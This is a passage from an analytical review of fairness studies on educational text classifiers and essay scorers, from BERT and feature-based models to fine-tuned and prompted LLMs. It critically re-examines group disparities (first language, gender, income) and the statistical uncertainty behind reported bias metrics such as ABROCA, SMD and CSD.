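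Four classifiers used 3,180 hand-built features, including common words and word pairs, TF-IDF scores, post length, coherence and readability measures, and counts from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into psychological categories. The other two were small neural networks, a CNN-LSTM and a Bi-LSTM, that used BERT's vectors. The researchers also retrained every classifier on equal numbers of posts from each group, which they call equal sampling, and tested it on the same posts as before.

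| Classifier | AUC | ABROCA, sex | Sex, equal sampling | ABROCA, first language | First language, equal sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.763 | 0.038 | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.023 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.752 | 0.062 | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.052 |
| Logistic regression | 0.758 | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| Support vector machine | 0.786 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 0.069 | 0.012 |
| CNN-LSTM with BERT | 0.795 | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.063 | 0.062 |
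| Bi-LSTM with BERT | 0.786 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.068 | 0.066 |

Sha and colleagues concluded that the BERT-based models were more accurate and the older, feature-based ones slightly fairer. The table supports both claims only weakly. The support vector machine, a feature-based model, had the same AUC as the BERT-based Bi-LSTM and a higher kappa (0.577 against 0.565). The fairness claim rests on feature-based models having the lowest (fairest) ABROCA for sex and for first language. But there were four feature-based models and only two BERT-based ones, so a feature-based model was more likely to have the lowest value by chance. On average, the BERT-based models had a lower ABROCA for sex (0.012 against 0.030) and a higher one for first language (0.066 against 0.055).

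All of these figures come from a single test split of about 741 posts. Given the standard error of 0.034 calculated earlier for the AUC gap, ABROCA would average at least 0.027 even if a classifier treated the two groups identically. Four of the six values for sex are about half of that or less, so their order is probably due to chance. For first language, the values for logistic regression and the random forest are barely above 0.027, while the other four are roughly twice that or more.

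Comparing two classifiers on the same posts cancels some of the error, because a post that is hard for one is often hard for the other. If the gaps of two classifiers correlate at 0.6, the standard error of the difference between those gaps is about 0.030. The gaps of logistic regression and the CNN-LSTM differ by 0.031, or about one standard error. The accuracy ranking is also unsettled, because the CNN-LSTM's AUC was only 0.009 higher than the support vector machine's, and the standard error of a single AUC on this test set is about 0.017.

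The AUC column has another oddity. In every row, the AUC lies within 0.004 of 0.5 + κ/2, where κ is Cohen's kappa. This relation holds when the AUC comes from yes-or-no decisions and the classifier marks about as many posts positive as the staff did. In that case

κ = TPR − FPR and AUC = (1 + TPR − FPR)/2.

The 2021 figures were probably calculated from decisions at one threshold, because an AUC from the full range of scores would normally be higher, and a simple classifier on BERT's vectors later reached 0.869 on posts from the same set. If so, ABROCA would lose its main advantage, comparing groups over many thresholds. The sampling error would hardly change (about 0.032 instead of 0.034).

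### Why second-language students fared worse

Five of the six classifiers did better for students with English as a first language. Naive Bayes, which had the largest ABROCA (0.084), favoured the other group. The support vector machine had a similar ABROCA (0.069), but its bias ran in the opposite direction. Because all the classifiers were tested on the same posts, the agreement among the five is weaker evidence than five independent results would be.

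If the disparity is real, a shortage of training examples doesn't explain it, because the classifiers did worse on second-language students' posts even though those students wrote more of the posts than first-language students did. Sha and colleagues suspect that the classifiers depend on proficient English, and that tools such as LIWC and BERT work best on standard English. Length may also matter. The second-language students' posts averaged 121 words and the others' 146, and a shorter post gives any classifier less evidence.

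This makes the effect of equal sampling hard to interpret. To balance the language groups, the researchers had to discard roughly 430 training posts, all from second-language students, and most classifiers already performed worse for that group. ABROCA for language still fell for five of the six classifiers. It fell from 0.069 to 0.012 for the support vector machine but by only 0.001 and 0.002 for the BERT-based models, and it rose for logistic regression. ABROCA for sex fell for all six.

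Equal sampling barely improved the most important group difference for the two most relevant models, so the claim in the paper's abstract that it could greatly enhance fairness is too strong. Dropping several hundred posts also has random effects on a classifier, and the study drew the smaller training set only once. Repeating the draw twenty times would show whether the support vector machine's improvement was typical. The researchers' later work on class balancing gave similarly mixed results for the forum posts.

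### What a probe can recover from BERT's vectors

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict something about the writer from a model's vectors. If it succeeds, the vectors contain that information, whether or not the model uses it for its main task.

In 2022, Sha and colleagues probed BERT with posts from an Australian university's learning management system. They started with 291,242 posts, removed those with fewer than five words and set aside 11,260 unlabelled ones for the probes. A logistic regression trained on 80% of the 11,260 predicted first-language background on the rest with an AUC of 0.686, and gender with an AUC of 0.591. With about 2,250 test posts, the standard error is about 0.01, so neither result is likely to be due to chance.

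It is less clear what the probe detected. Students choose their courses, and a course with many international students has its own vocabulary, so the probe may partly have recognised topics rather than learners' English. The random split could also have put posts by the same student in both the training and test sets. The study did not probe simple word counts, which may well reveal first language too. The result therefore shows that BERT's vectors contain clues to who wrote a post, but not that they contain more clues than word counts do.

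A probe also can't show whether those clues affect the classifier's decisions. Suppose the classifier calculates a score w · x + b, where x is the post's vector, w contains the learned weights and b is a constant. If posts with the same meaning have vectors that differ by d depending on the writer's group, their scores differ by w · d. For vectors of two numbers and w = (2, 0), a difference in only the second number doesn't change the score, even if a probe can detect it.

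- If d = (0, 3), a probe can easily tell the groups apart by the second number, but w · d = 0 and every score stays the same.
- If d = (0.5, 0), the groups are much harder to tell apart, but w · d = 1. In a logistic regression, that is enough to raise a probability from 0.50 to 0.73.

Removing group information from the vectors can reduce disparities, but the amount of group information a probe can find is a poor predictor of how large the disparities are.

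### Further pre-training on student posts

Developers can continue BERT's pre-training on unlabelled texts from their own field, which requires no labelling. When BERT is trained to predict hidden words in forum posts, it adapts to how students write. In 2022, Sha and colleagues tested whether this also makes a classifier fairer and whether the choice of posts matters.

They had 213,940 unlabelled posts and proceeded in three steps:

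1. They built a seed set of 500 labelled posts in which both groups had the same mix of labels and, as far as possible, posts of similar difficulty.
2. They trained classifiers on the seed set to guess a writer's group, and picked unlabelled posts on which the guess was least certain. One method, *least confident*, took posts with a predicted probability nearest to 0.5. A second, *committee*, took posts on which ten classifiers disagreed. A third used a model that predicts how much each post would reduce the expected error.
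3. They continued BERT's pre-training on 5% of the pool, measured the current gap in accuracy, and took more posts from the less accurately classified group in the next round, for up to six rounds.

The two simpler baselines were random posts and equal numbers of posts from each group. After each run, a logistic regression classified the labelled posts as relevant to the course content or not, based on their vectors.

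| Posts for further pre-training | Rounds | Language probe, AUC | Task, AUC | ABROCA, first language | ABROCA, gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.686 | 0.869 | 0.086 | 0.057 |
| Random | 1 | 0.692 | 0.876 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| Random | 6 | 0.688 | 0.889 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| Equal numbers | 1 | 0.670 | 0.883 | 0.079 | 0.066 |
| Equal numbers | 6 | 0.621 | 0.889 | 0.095 | 0.066 |
| Committee | 1 | 0.591 | 0.879 | 0.105 | 0.059 |
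| Predicted error reduction | 1 | 0.589 | 0.876 | 0.069 | 0.055 |
| Least confident | 1 | 0.573 | 0.878 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| Least confident | 6 | 0.525 | 0.891 | 0.041 | 0.031 |

(The first two AUC columns are for the language experiment.)

Six rounds of added forum posts raised the classifier's accuracy to nearly the same level whether the posts were random (0.889) or carefully chosen (0.891), so almost all of the gain came from adding posts of any kind. The random posts apparently made the classifier less fair, while the carefully chosen posts apparently made it much fairer, cutting ABROCA for first language to less than half its original value. A developer who looked only at accuracy would miss this difference.

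The disparity in the unmodified model is more convincing than those in the 2021 study. Its AUC gap of 0.086 is about three times the standard error, which is roughly 0.028 for a test set of about 640 posts and an AUC near 0.87. The changes in the gap are less certain. The rise from 0.086 to 0.112 is smaller than one standard error, although testing on the same posts removes some of the noise. The fall to 0.041 is larger, but the researchers ran six rounds only for the selection method that had done best after one round, and the best result in a single comparison is often partly due to luck.

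The unmodified model's scores are another hint of noise. Its task AUC was 0.869 in the language experiment and 0.882 in the gender experiment, although the task and method were the same. This is most likely because the two experiments set aside different posts.

The results partly support the theory behind the method, that a model with less information about the group will treat the groups more equally. Across the nine versions in the table, the probe's AUC and ABROCA for first language have a correlation of about 0.72. However, the committee method cut the probe's AUC to 0.591 while ABROCA rose to 0.105. Equal numbers over six rounds also made the writer's background harder to detect, but ABROCA rose slightly. A developer who used the probe instead of a fairness test would have missed both increases in ABROCA.

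The researchers debiased the model for first language and for gender in separate experiments, so it is unknown whether a version that treats language groups more equally also treats men and women more equally. The method also needs a large pool of unlabelled posts and information about who wrote them. A university may have both, but a school with 600 scored answers probably has neither.

### Word associations in German peer reviews

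Probes look for information about the writer. The *Word Embedding Association Test* (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in 2017, looks for stereotypes in the vectors of words. It needs two sets of target words, X and Y, such as native and foreign names, and two sets of attribute words, A and B, such as pleasant and unpleasant words. For each target word w, it calculates

s(w) = average cos(w, a) over A − average cos(w, b) over B.

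The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A positive s(w) means that the word lies closer to the pleasant words. The effect size is

d = (average s over X − average s over Y) / SD of s over all target words.

Suppose two native names have values of 0.10 and 0.06, and two foreign names have values of 0.02 and −0.02. The averages are 0.08 and 0, the standard deviation is 0.045, and the effect size is about 1.8, close to the maximum of 2. If all four values were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.8. A large effect size therefore means that the two sets of names differ consistently, but the difference may be small.

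Wambsganss and colleagues applied German versions of nine such tests to their 9,165 peer reviews and to three pre-trained models. Three tests, which they group as racial bias, concern names and pleasantness. Three concern gender, for instance whether men's names lie closer to career words and women's to family words. The other three are "conceptual", and two of these measure whether flowers are associated with pleasantness more than insects are, and musical instruments more than weapons. Few people would object to those two associations, so conceptual bias in these results is mostly harmless.

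The researchers first searched the reviews for sentences in which target and attribute words appeared together, and found six in the entire corpus. They describe this as an absence of significant bias, but six sentences are too few to tell. The students had little reason to mention names, insects or weapons, because they were reviewing one another's business models in a process that hid the names of writer and reviewer.

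They then trained word vectors from scratch on the reviews, using GloVe. They couldn't run eight of the nine tests because the reviews didn't contain the necessary words. The ninth, on names and careers, gave an effect size of −0.748, meaning women's names were closer to career words than men's names were, the reverse of the stereotype. But the result was unstable. For the last three years of data, the effect size was −0.91 overall, 0.39 for reviews by men and 0 for reviews by women. A corpus of 9,165 short texts is too small to give reliable vectors for rare words.

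All the words appeared in the pre-trained models' training data, and the models showed strong associations. On the three name tests, the average effect size was 1.25 for German BERT and 1.75 for German GPT-2, both in favour of native names.

Wambsganss and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on the reviews. BERT was trained to predict hidden words, GPT-2 to continue texts, and T5 to translate reviews from English into German, so none was trained as a classifier. Gender associations changed least. German BERT changed most, on both the name tests and the conceptual tests, while GPT-2 barely changed. Whether men or women wrote the reviews made almost no difference. German BERT's effect size for names and careers was 0.62 either way, and no value for any of the three models differed by more than 0.02.

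### Do biased vectors lead to biased decisions?

The evidence doesn't suggest that a school could predict unfair decisions by checking a pre-trained model's word associations before labelling any data. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues (2021), cited in *Your fairness may vary* (Baldini, Wei and colleagues, 2021), found that measures of bias inside language representations don't correlate with measures of bias in applications. Wambsganss and colleagues similarly conclude that bias in a pre-trained model need not carry over to a model fine-tuned for a particular task.

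Bias does carry over in some cases. Sha and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Minot and colleagues in which gender bias from a pre-trained model spread to classifiers of medical texts. The two findings are compatible, because an association can cause harm in one task even if the strength of such associations does not predict which models will cause harm in general.

The probe example shows why it is hard to predict whether an association in a pretrained model will affect a classifier. Fine-tuning gives the classifier new weights and usually changes the vectors too, so an association matters only if the words involved appear in students' texts and the final classifier is sensitive to the direction that encodes the association. Associations with foreign names can affect a classifier for essays about family life but can hardly affect one for anonymous comments on business models, which rarely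 contain such names.

Testing a classifier's decisions is more informative and often just as easy. A developer who worries about names can replace native names with foreign ones in a few hundred essays and count how many scores change. This test wouldn't show whether the classifier undervalues learner English. A similar test for that is much harder to make, because it requires rewriting essays in another style without changing their content.

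### Essay scorers fail in different ways

Yang and colleagues compared five essay scorers, each trained on essays answering the same question it would mark. There were 12 questions with about 1,700 essays each, and with five-fold cross-validation each scorer trained on fewer than 1,400 essays per question. The table shows the number of questions on which a scorer's errors depended significantly on whether students were economically disadvantaged. OSA detects scores that are less accurate for one group, OSD detects scores that are too high or too low for one group, and CSD detects differences between groups in the machine scores of students with the same human score.

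| Scorer | Design | QWK | OSA | OSD | CSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | Hand-built features | 0.733 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| SKIPFLOW-LSTM | Neural, no BERT | 0.739 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| CNN-LSTM with attention | Neural, no BERT | 0.789 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| R²BERT | Fine-tuned BERT | 0.777 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| BERT, three layers | First three layers of BERT | 0.811 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

BERT with three layers was the most accurate scorer, and it was flagged for unfairness on no more questions than the feature-based scorer. But the two failed on different metrics. The feature-based scorer shifted one income group's average score on two questions, while the BERT-based scorers gave different scores to richer and poorer students whom human raters had scored alike. The feature-based scorer's two significant effects explained about 3.4% of the variance in errors on average, compared with about 1.9% for the three-layer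 BERT's three significant effects.

Some of these flags are probably due to chance. Each scorer was tested 36 times (three metrics on 12 questions), so about two results would be significant at the 5% level even for a scorer with no bias, and the feature-based scorer had two. Both BERT models had three flags on one metric, which is harder to attribute to chance because it would happen only about 2% of the time. Those flags could still come from noisy human scores, which can produce a CSD in a fair scorer when one group writes better essays on average.

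SKIPFLOW-LSTM, a neural network that measures how well the sentences of an essay fit together, was much worse than the others, with an average error that differed between the income groups by 0.31 points on a scale from 1 to 6. It also accounts for much of the evidence that question-specific scorers are more biased than broadly trained ones. Without it, the question-specific scorers fail on an average of 0 questions for OSA, 0.5 for OSD and 2.5 for CSD, compared with 0.5, 2.25 and 1.25 for the broad ones, so the broad scorers do better only on CSD. "Neural" is also too coarse a category for a fairness comparison, because one of the two neural designs without BERT had the worst results and the other had some of the better ones.

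*A Fairness Evaluation of Automated Methods for Scoring Text Evidence Usage in Writing* (Litman, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reached a similar conclusion earlier, with fewer models. It compared a feature-based scorer, a neural one and a hybrid on essays by upper elementary pupils. The three had different types of bias, involving gender, race and socioeconomic status. The essays all answered the same question, and the researchers could analyse race only for African American pupils because the other groups, including the 12.1% of pupils who identified as white, were too small. The study can therefore show that the type of bias varies with the design, but not which design is generally fairer.

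### Large group differences in a newer essay scorer

Most of these comparisons use models that are several years old. ModernBERT, released in 2024, can process about 8,000 tokens at a time, compared with BERT's 512, so it can process a long essay whole. Ormerod (2025), in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, trained it on 15,594 essays from the collection that Yang and colleagues used and tested it on 10,402 others. The QWK was 0.860, above the 0.745 between human raters.

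The standardised mean difference (SMD) was −0.59 for English language learners, −0.51 for students with disabilities, −0.36 for economically disadvantaged students and 0.44 for Asian and Pacific Islander students, all well outside the usual limits of 0.10 or 0.15. Ormerod calls the values higher than expected and warns that SMDs can be unreliable for small groups. That warning applies to the 73 test essays by Native American students, but not to the 4,252 by economically disadvantaged students.

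The values are hard to reconcile with the scorer's accuracy. The SMD for all students was −0.02, so if disadvantaged students had −0.36, everyone else must have had about 0.21. Because the standard deviation of the scores is roughly one point, the scorer would have marked poorer students' essays about a third of a point too low and the others a fifth of a point too high. But it matched the human score exactly on 67% of the essays. If nearly all the misses were by one point, more than four-fifths of them would have to be too low for poorer students or too high for the others. Yang and colleagues' BERT scorers, on essays from the same collection, showed no significant shift by income on any question.

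The direction is also unusual. An inaccurate scorer tends to pull marks towards the middle, which raises the average of low-scoring groups, as Loukina and colleagues found with simulated noise, but here those groups lose marks. A likelier explanation is that the published figures partly measure how far each group's average lies from the average of all students, which would reflect a gap in the human scores as well as the model's errors. The raw group averages would show whether this is right.

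Ormerod also marked argument parts and language errors in the essays before training, which raised QWK to 0.866 and moved the SMD for English language learners to −0.54. This change is weak evidence about fairness until it is clear what the SMDs measure. The study also has no feature-based scorer for comparison.

### Model size and random seeds

If pre-training itself affected fairness, we might expect more of it to help or harm consistently. Baldini and colleagues tested this in 2021 by fine-tuning 14 pre-trained models, with 12 million to 400 million parameters, to recognise toxic comments in two English datasets from outside education. They measured the equalised-odds gap between comments that mention religion, race or gender and comments that don't. These groups are defined by topic, whereas educational studies usually compare groups of writers.

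Larger models had slightly smaller gaps, but the relation was weak. The correlation between size and gap was −0.357 in one dataset and −0.188 in the other, so size explains about 13% and 4% of the variation. The calculation may overstate the certainty of this relation because it treats repeated runs of the same model as independent evidence. The 14 models, all small by current standards, also differed in design and pre-training data, so the effect of size cannot be isolated.

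The random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final layer, had a much larger effect. On the smaller dataset, one large model's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) stayed between 0.79 and 0.80 across seeds, while its equalised-odds gap ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. A developer who trained it only once could have found it to be among the fairest or the least fair models in the study.

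More training data sometimes reduced this problem. On the larger dataset, the equalised-odds gap generally kept shrinking after balanced accuracy stopped improving, so a project that stops labelling when accuracy levels off may miss further gains in fairness. On the smaller dataset, the gap fluctuated with no clear trend.

This variation between training runs, along with the sampling error of the test set, affects any comparison of a BERT-type model with a simpler classifier on a few thousand texts. The 2021 forum study reports one result for each classifier and training sample. To tell whether a difference comes from the model design or from chance in a single run, a developer would need to train each candidate with perhaps ten random seeds and compare the spread of results.

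Adjusting a trained model can affect fairness as much as choosing a different one. For BERT on the larger toxicity dataset, Baldini and colleagues reduced the gap between comments that do and don't mention religion from 0.18 to 0.08 by changing only the predicted probabilities. Across all 14 models on that dataset, the gap varied by about 0.10. The adjustment takes seconds or minutes on a laptop, but it needs reliable error rates for each group, which a few hundred student texts may not provide.

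## Do large language models reduce the disparities or move them?

A school can fine-tune an LLM on its own labelled texts, as it would BERT, or prompt it with instructions and perhaps a few scored examples. Fine-tuning usually gives more accurate scores. Liu, Lu and Qi (2025), in *Comparing GPT-based approaches in automated writing evaluation*, found that fine-tuned GPT models consistently outperformed GPT-4 without fine-tuning, and that adding examples to the prompt did not clearly help. But a more accurate model's remaining errors can still disadvantage one group. On the evidence so far, LLMs tend to change where disparities appear more than they remove them.

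### A large model fine-tuned on 480 essays

Gayed (2026), in *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, tested a very large model fine-tuned on a small dataset. Gayed had fine-tuned Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter model that anyone can download, on 480 essays from TOEFL, an English test that universities use for admissions. The essays answered only two questions. The fine-tuning method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The model learned to output a score from 0 to 5 in half-point steps.

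The test data were 12,100 TOEFL essays on eight other questions, with 1,100 essays from speakers of each of 11 first languages. The public version gives human scores only as three bands: low (1.0 to 2.0), medium (2.5 to 3.5) and high (4.0 to 5.0). Gayed sorted the model's scores into the same bands. The model's band matched the human band for 77.8% of essays, with a QWK of 0.702. QWK varied little between questions, from 0.677 to 0.730, and the model did no better on the two questions closest in topic to the training questions.

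An earlier version of the model reached a QWK of 0.828 on new essays about the training questions. Gayed attributes the drop mainly to the bands, because a score of 2.5 instead of 2.0 now counts as a whole band of error. The bands are probably only part of the reason, because two GPT models that Liu, Lu and Qi fine-tuned on 3,192 essays from this collection reached 0.81 on the same three bands, although they had trained on the same eight questions.

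Accuracy was stable, but in every band the model gave higher scores to speakers of German, French, Spanish and Italian than to speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The difference averaged 0.33 points among medium-band essays, 0.30 among high-band ones and 0.21 among low-band ones. The table gives each language's *offset*, the average distance between its speakers' scores and those of all writers in the same band, in standard deviations.

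| First language | Share that human raters put in the high band | Training essays | Offset | Correct, medium band | Correct, high band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | 26 | +0.55 | 63.6% | 85.6% |
| French | 41.8% | 23 | +0.32 | 76.4% | 79.3% |
| Hindi | 58.4% | 13 | +0.29 | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Spanish | 41.6% | 52 | +0.11 | 84.2% | 75.1% |
| Turkish | 35.8% | 9 | −0.01 | 86.7% | 74.4% |
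| Italian | 28.5% | 5 | −0.01 | 83.9% | 70.6% |
| Telugu | 31.5% | 7 | −0.10 | 89.2% | 68.6% |
| Chinese | 25.0% | 83 | −0.23 | 89.4% | 57.5% |
| Arabic | 18.1% | 30 | −0.24 | 89.8% | 59.3% |
| Japanese | 17.1% | 50 | −0.34 | 91.9% | 51.6% |
| Korean | 23.0% | 56 | −0.34 | 88.5% | 57.7% |

Region only roughly describes the pattern. Hindi speakers had a larger positive offset than Spanish or Italian speakers, and Arabic speakers had about the same offset as Chinese speakers. The languages ranked in nearly the same order in all three bands, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.96, so the order is unlikely to be due to chance.

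### The same offset at two cut-offs

Suppose the model scores German speakers' essays half a point too high and Japanese speakers' essays half a point too low. If an essay deserves 3.5, which is in the medium band, a German speaker gets 4.0 and moves up to the high band, while a Japanese speaker gets 3.0 and stays in the medium band. If an essay deserves 4.0, a German speaker gets 4.5 and stays in the high band, while a Japanese speaker gets 3.5 and drops to the medium band.

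Gayed's accuracy figures follow this pattern. In the medium band, the model correctly scored 92% of Japanese speakers' essays but only 64% of German speakers'. In the high band, it correctly scored 52% of Japanese speakers' essays and 86% of German speakers'. If a university admitted only students in the high band, about 91 of the 188 Japanese speakers who qualified under human scoring would be rejected, and up to 150 of the 412 German speakers in the medium band would be admitted by mistake.

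At the boundary between low and medium, lower accuracy benefits the affected students. The model placed 52% of the low-band essays by European-language writers in a higher band, compared with 34% of those by East Asian-language writers. An accuracy table would show the model doing worse for European-language writers, although its errors would let more of them pass a course they should have failed.

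Overall agreement hides all this. It was 76.5% for German speakers and 79.1% for Japanese speakers, so a university that checked only this figure would conclude that the model served Japanese speakers slightly better. Group averages might not reveal the problem either, because the model raised 84 of the Japanese speakers' low-band essays and lowered 91 of their high-band ones, and the 55 errors in the medium band could move the average in either direction. A conditional metric such as CSD is better suited to finding the harm to strong Japanese writers.

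### Why the training essays don't explain the offset

The disparities do not seem to come from representation bias, although some languages had fewer than ten of the 480 training essays. Gayed found that speakers of well-represented languages did not get higher scores. Korean and Spanish had almost the same number of training essays (56 and 52) but offsets of opposite sign. Chinese had the most essays and a negative offset, while Italian had five and an offset of almost exactly zero. Across the 11 languages, the correlation between number of training essays and offset was −0.43.

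That correlation is imprecise because it covers only 11 languages (95% interval about −0.82 to 0.23). It still makes a shortage of examples an unlikely cause. But Gayed counted how many essays each group contributed, not what scores they had. If most of the Korean speakers' training essays had low scores, the model could have learned to associate their style with low scores, and more such essays would have strengthened the association. Gayed also gives no offsets for Gemma before fine-tuning, so the 480 essays may have created the offset, reduced it or left it unchanged.

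### Do the bands hide real differences in quality?

Gayed also considers an explanation other than bias. An essay in the high band may deserve 4.0 or 5.0. If German speakers' essays cluster near the top of the band and Japanese speakers' near the bottom, an accurate model should score the German speakers' essays higher.

The offsets fit this explanation well. Across the 11 languages, they correlate at 0.94 with the share of essays that human raters put in the high band. However, they would also correlate this way if the model recognised a group's style and moved each score towards that group's average, as Loukina and colleagues' separate models for each first language did.

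A rough calculation can show how large the hidden differences might be. Human raters put 7.3% of the European-language essays in the low band and 43.3% in the high band, compared with 15.2% and 21.7% of the East Asian essays. If each region's scores are normally distributed and the cutoffs between bands are 2.25 and 3.75, these shares imply average scores of about 3.59 and 3.10. The average within each band can then be calculated from the part of the distribution inside that band.

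Chance errors in the human scores hide further differences, for the same reason that they can inflate CSD in a fair scorer. If 80% of the variation in human scores reflects real quality, a fifth of the 0.49-point difference between the regions' averages remains as a gap in real quality within each band. The last column includes this effect.

| Band | Gap in the model's scores | Expected gap in human scores | Expected gap in true quality |
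|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Medium | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| High | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

On these assumptions, real differences in quality would explain between half and two-thirds of the gap, and the rest could be bias. The result depends heavily on how consistent the raters were. If only 55% of the variation in their scores reflected real quality, differences in quality would explain nearly all of the gap. The original half-point scores would give a much better estimate, but the public collection doesn't include them. A second rating of a few hundred essays would also help.

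### An earlier model also favoured German speakers

In *Enhancing GPT-based automated essay scoring*, Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 2,640 essays from the same collection and tested it on 880 others, 220 each from speakers of Chinese, French, German and Spanish. According to Gayed, the model was more lenient than the human raters for all four groups and met ETS's standards only for the Spanish speakers. It was most lenient towards the German speakers, with a standardised mean difference of 0.29. It put all four of the German speakers' low-band essays in the medium band, although four essays are too few to support a firm conclusion.

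Two models from different companies, one trained on more than five times as many essays, both favoured German speakers. Gayed reasonably infers that the cause may be features of the writing that both models reward. But the agreement can't show whether those features deserve higher scores, because both studies used human scores from the same collection. If many of the German speakers' essays deserve higher scores than their band suggests, any good scorer will appear to favour them.

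The size of the GPT-3.5 figure can't be compared with Gayed's offset of 0.55, because the first measures how far the model departs from the human raters and the second measures how far German speakers score above other writers in the same band. Gayed's result therefore doesn't show whether the German speakers' scores were too high, the Japanese speakers' too low, or both.

### Prompted models beside trained scorers

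A prompted LLM never learns from a school's labels, so it can't copy the habits of a few local graders. It does have whatever standards it acquired from its general training. *Evaluating LLM-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (Huang and Wilson, 2025) compared three prompted models with Project Essay Grade (PEG), a trained commercial scorer that uses more than 800 linguistic features, on 541 essays by American pupils in Grades 3 and 4. Roughly 40% of the pupils were English language learners (ELLs).

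The study used three kinds of prompt. The first gave the task and the rubric and asked the model to reason step by step. The second also told the model to act as an experienced rater who knows how children of this age write. The third also included five scored essays. GPT-4o's QWK rose from 0.46 with the first prompt to 0.72 with the third, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.30 to 0.69. The table gives the results for the third prompt.

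| Scorer | QWK, non-ELL | QWK, ELL | Extra squared error for ELLs (OSA) | Variance that ELL status adds (CSD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEG (trained) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 6.29* | 0.006 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 0.67 | −0.08 | 0.010* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.009* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.50 | 0.016* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant result. Total scores ran from 6 to 30.)

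Huang and Wilson conclude that the LLMs reduced the more visible bias but left subtler differences that appear once the human score is taken into account. The reduction is fairly well supported, because PEG's errors were clearly larger for ELLs and the LLMs' were not. The evidence for the subtler differences is weaker. PEG's CSD of 0.006 was not statistically significant and Gemini's 0.009 was, but the two values are very close. All four scorers may well treat equally able ELLs and non-ELLs differently to about the same degree.

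GPT-4o's errors were about the same size for both groups, but its QWK was 0.07 lower for ELLs. This can happen when one group's scores cover a narrower range, because errors of the same size then lower QWK more. PEG had the widest gap, but it still agreed with human raters on ELLs' essays at least as well as any of the LLMs. A school that chose the scorer with the smallest gap could therefore end up with less accurate scores for ELLs.

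Plasencia-Calaña made a similar comparison on *PERSUADE*, the collection of American school essays that several of the studies above used. The trained scorer, a set of decision trees with hand-built features, agreed more closely with human raters than the prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, on every question. The table shows the published equalised-odds gaps between male and female students, averaged over eight questions.

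| Score level | GPT-4o-mini, prompted | Decision trees, trained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 2 to 4 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 5 and 6 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The gender gap was larger for the LLM at the bottom and middle of the scale and larger for the trained scorer at the top. The LLM's near-zero gaps at the top probably reflect GPT-4o-mini's trouble assigning extreme scores rather than fairness, since a scorer that never gives a 6 has a gap of zero at that level. Gaps at the extremes are also noisy because few essays have extreme scores.

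A ninth question, about seeking multiple opinions, showed the main advantage of prompting. Students' demographics alone predicted the human scores on this question with a QWK of 0.81. The trained scorer had large gaps, reaching 0.75 between ELLs and others at score level 4, compared with 0.12 for GPT-4o-mini. The trained scorer had evidently learned the link between group and score from its training essays, which GPT-4o-mini was not trained on. But GPT-4o-mini still had a gap of 0.40 between ELLs and others at score level 2.

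Latif and colleagues' small study of gender is the only direct comparison of an LLM and BERT on group gaps. GPT-3.5 had a slightly larger gender gap than BERT, but the test sets were too small to tell whether the gaps really differed. In related work that Gayed cites, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 was on average 9.1% more accurate than fine-tuned BERT on six science tasks.

### Can an LLM tell who wrote the essay?

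Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, asked GPT-4o to guess the gender and language background of the writers of about 5,600 *PERSUADE* essays and, in separate sessions, to score the same essays. The model guessed gender for only 8% of essays but language background for 99%, and 82% of its language guesses were correct.

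About 90% of the writers were native English speakers, so guessing "native" every time would have been right more often than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o beat that rule on only one of the six essay questions, the one where a quarter of the writers were non-native.

When GPT-4o had correctly predicted the writer's background, its average scoring error was 0.21 points larger for non-native than for native writers on a scale from 1 to 6. When its prediction was wrong or missing, its errors for the two groups were about equal. Gender made little difference either way.

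Yang and colleagues connect this to the group information in a model's internal representations. The guess is unlikely to have changed the score, because each session started afresh. A simpler explanation is that the guess and the larger scoring errors both come from the same features of the text. Essays with many typical learner mistakes are the easiest to identify as non-native, and GPT-4o and a human rater are also most likely to disagree about how much the mistakes matter in these essays. Yang and colleagues cite only one earlier fairness study of prompted essay scoring, from 2023, which found that GPT-4's bias did not vary significantly by gender or first language.

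### Changing the style and keeping the content

Researchers can test the effect of style directly by rewriting a text and scoring both versions. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then made three altered versions of each answer, one with grammar errors, one with informal language and one with non-native phrasing. Two open models of similar size graded all the answers from 1 to 10. The models were explicitly told not to penalise grammar, spelling, informal language or style. The table gives the average number of points each model deducted from the essays.

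| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | Qwen 2.5 (72 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

In mathematics and programming, 11 of the 12 comparisons showed no significant penalty. In the other, Qwen deducted 0.40 points for non-native phrasing in mathematics. An essay's quality depends partly on its style, but the correctness of an equation does not.

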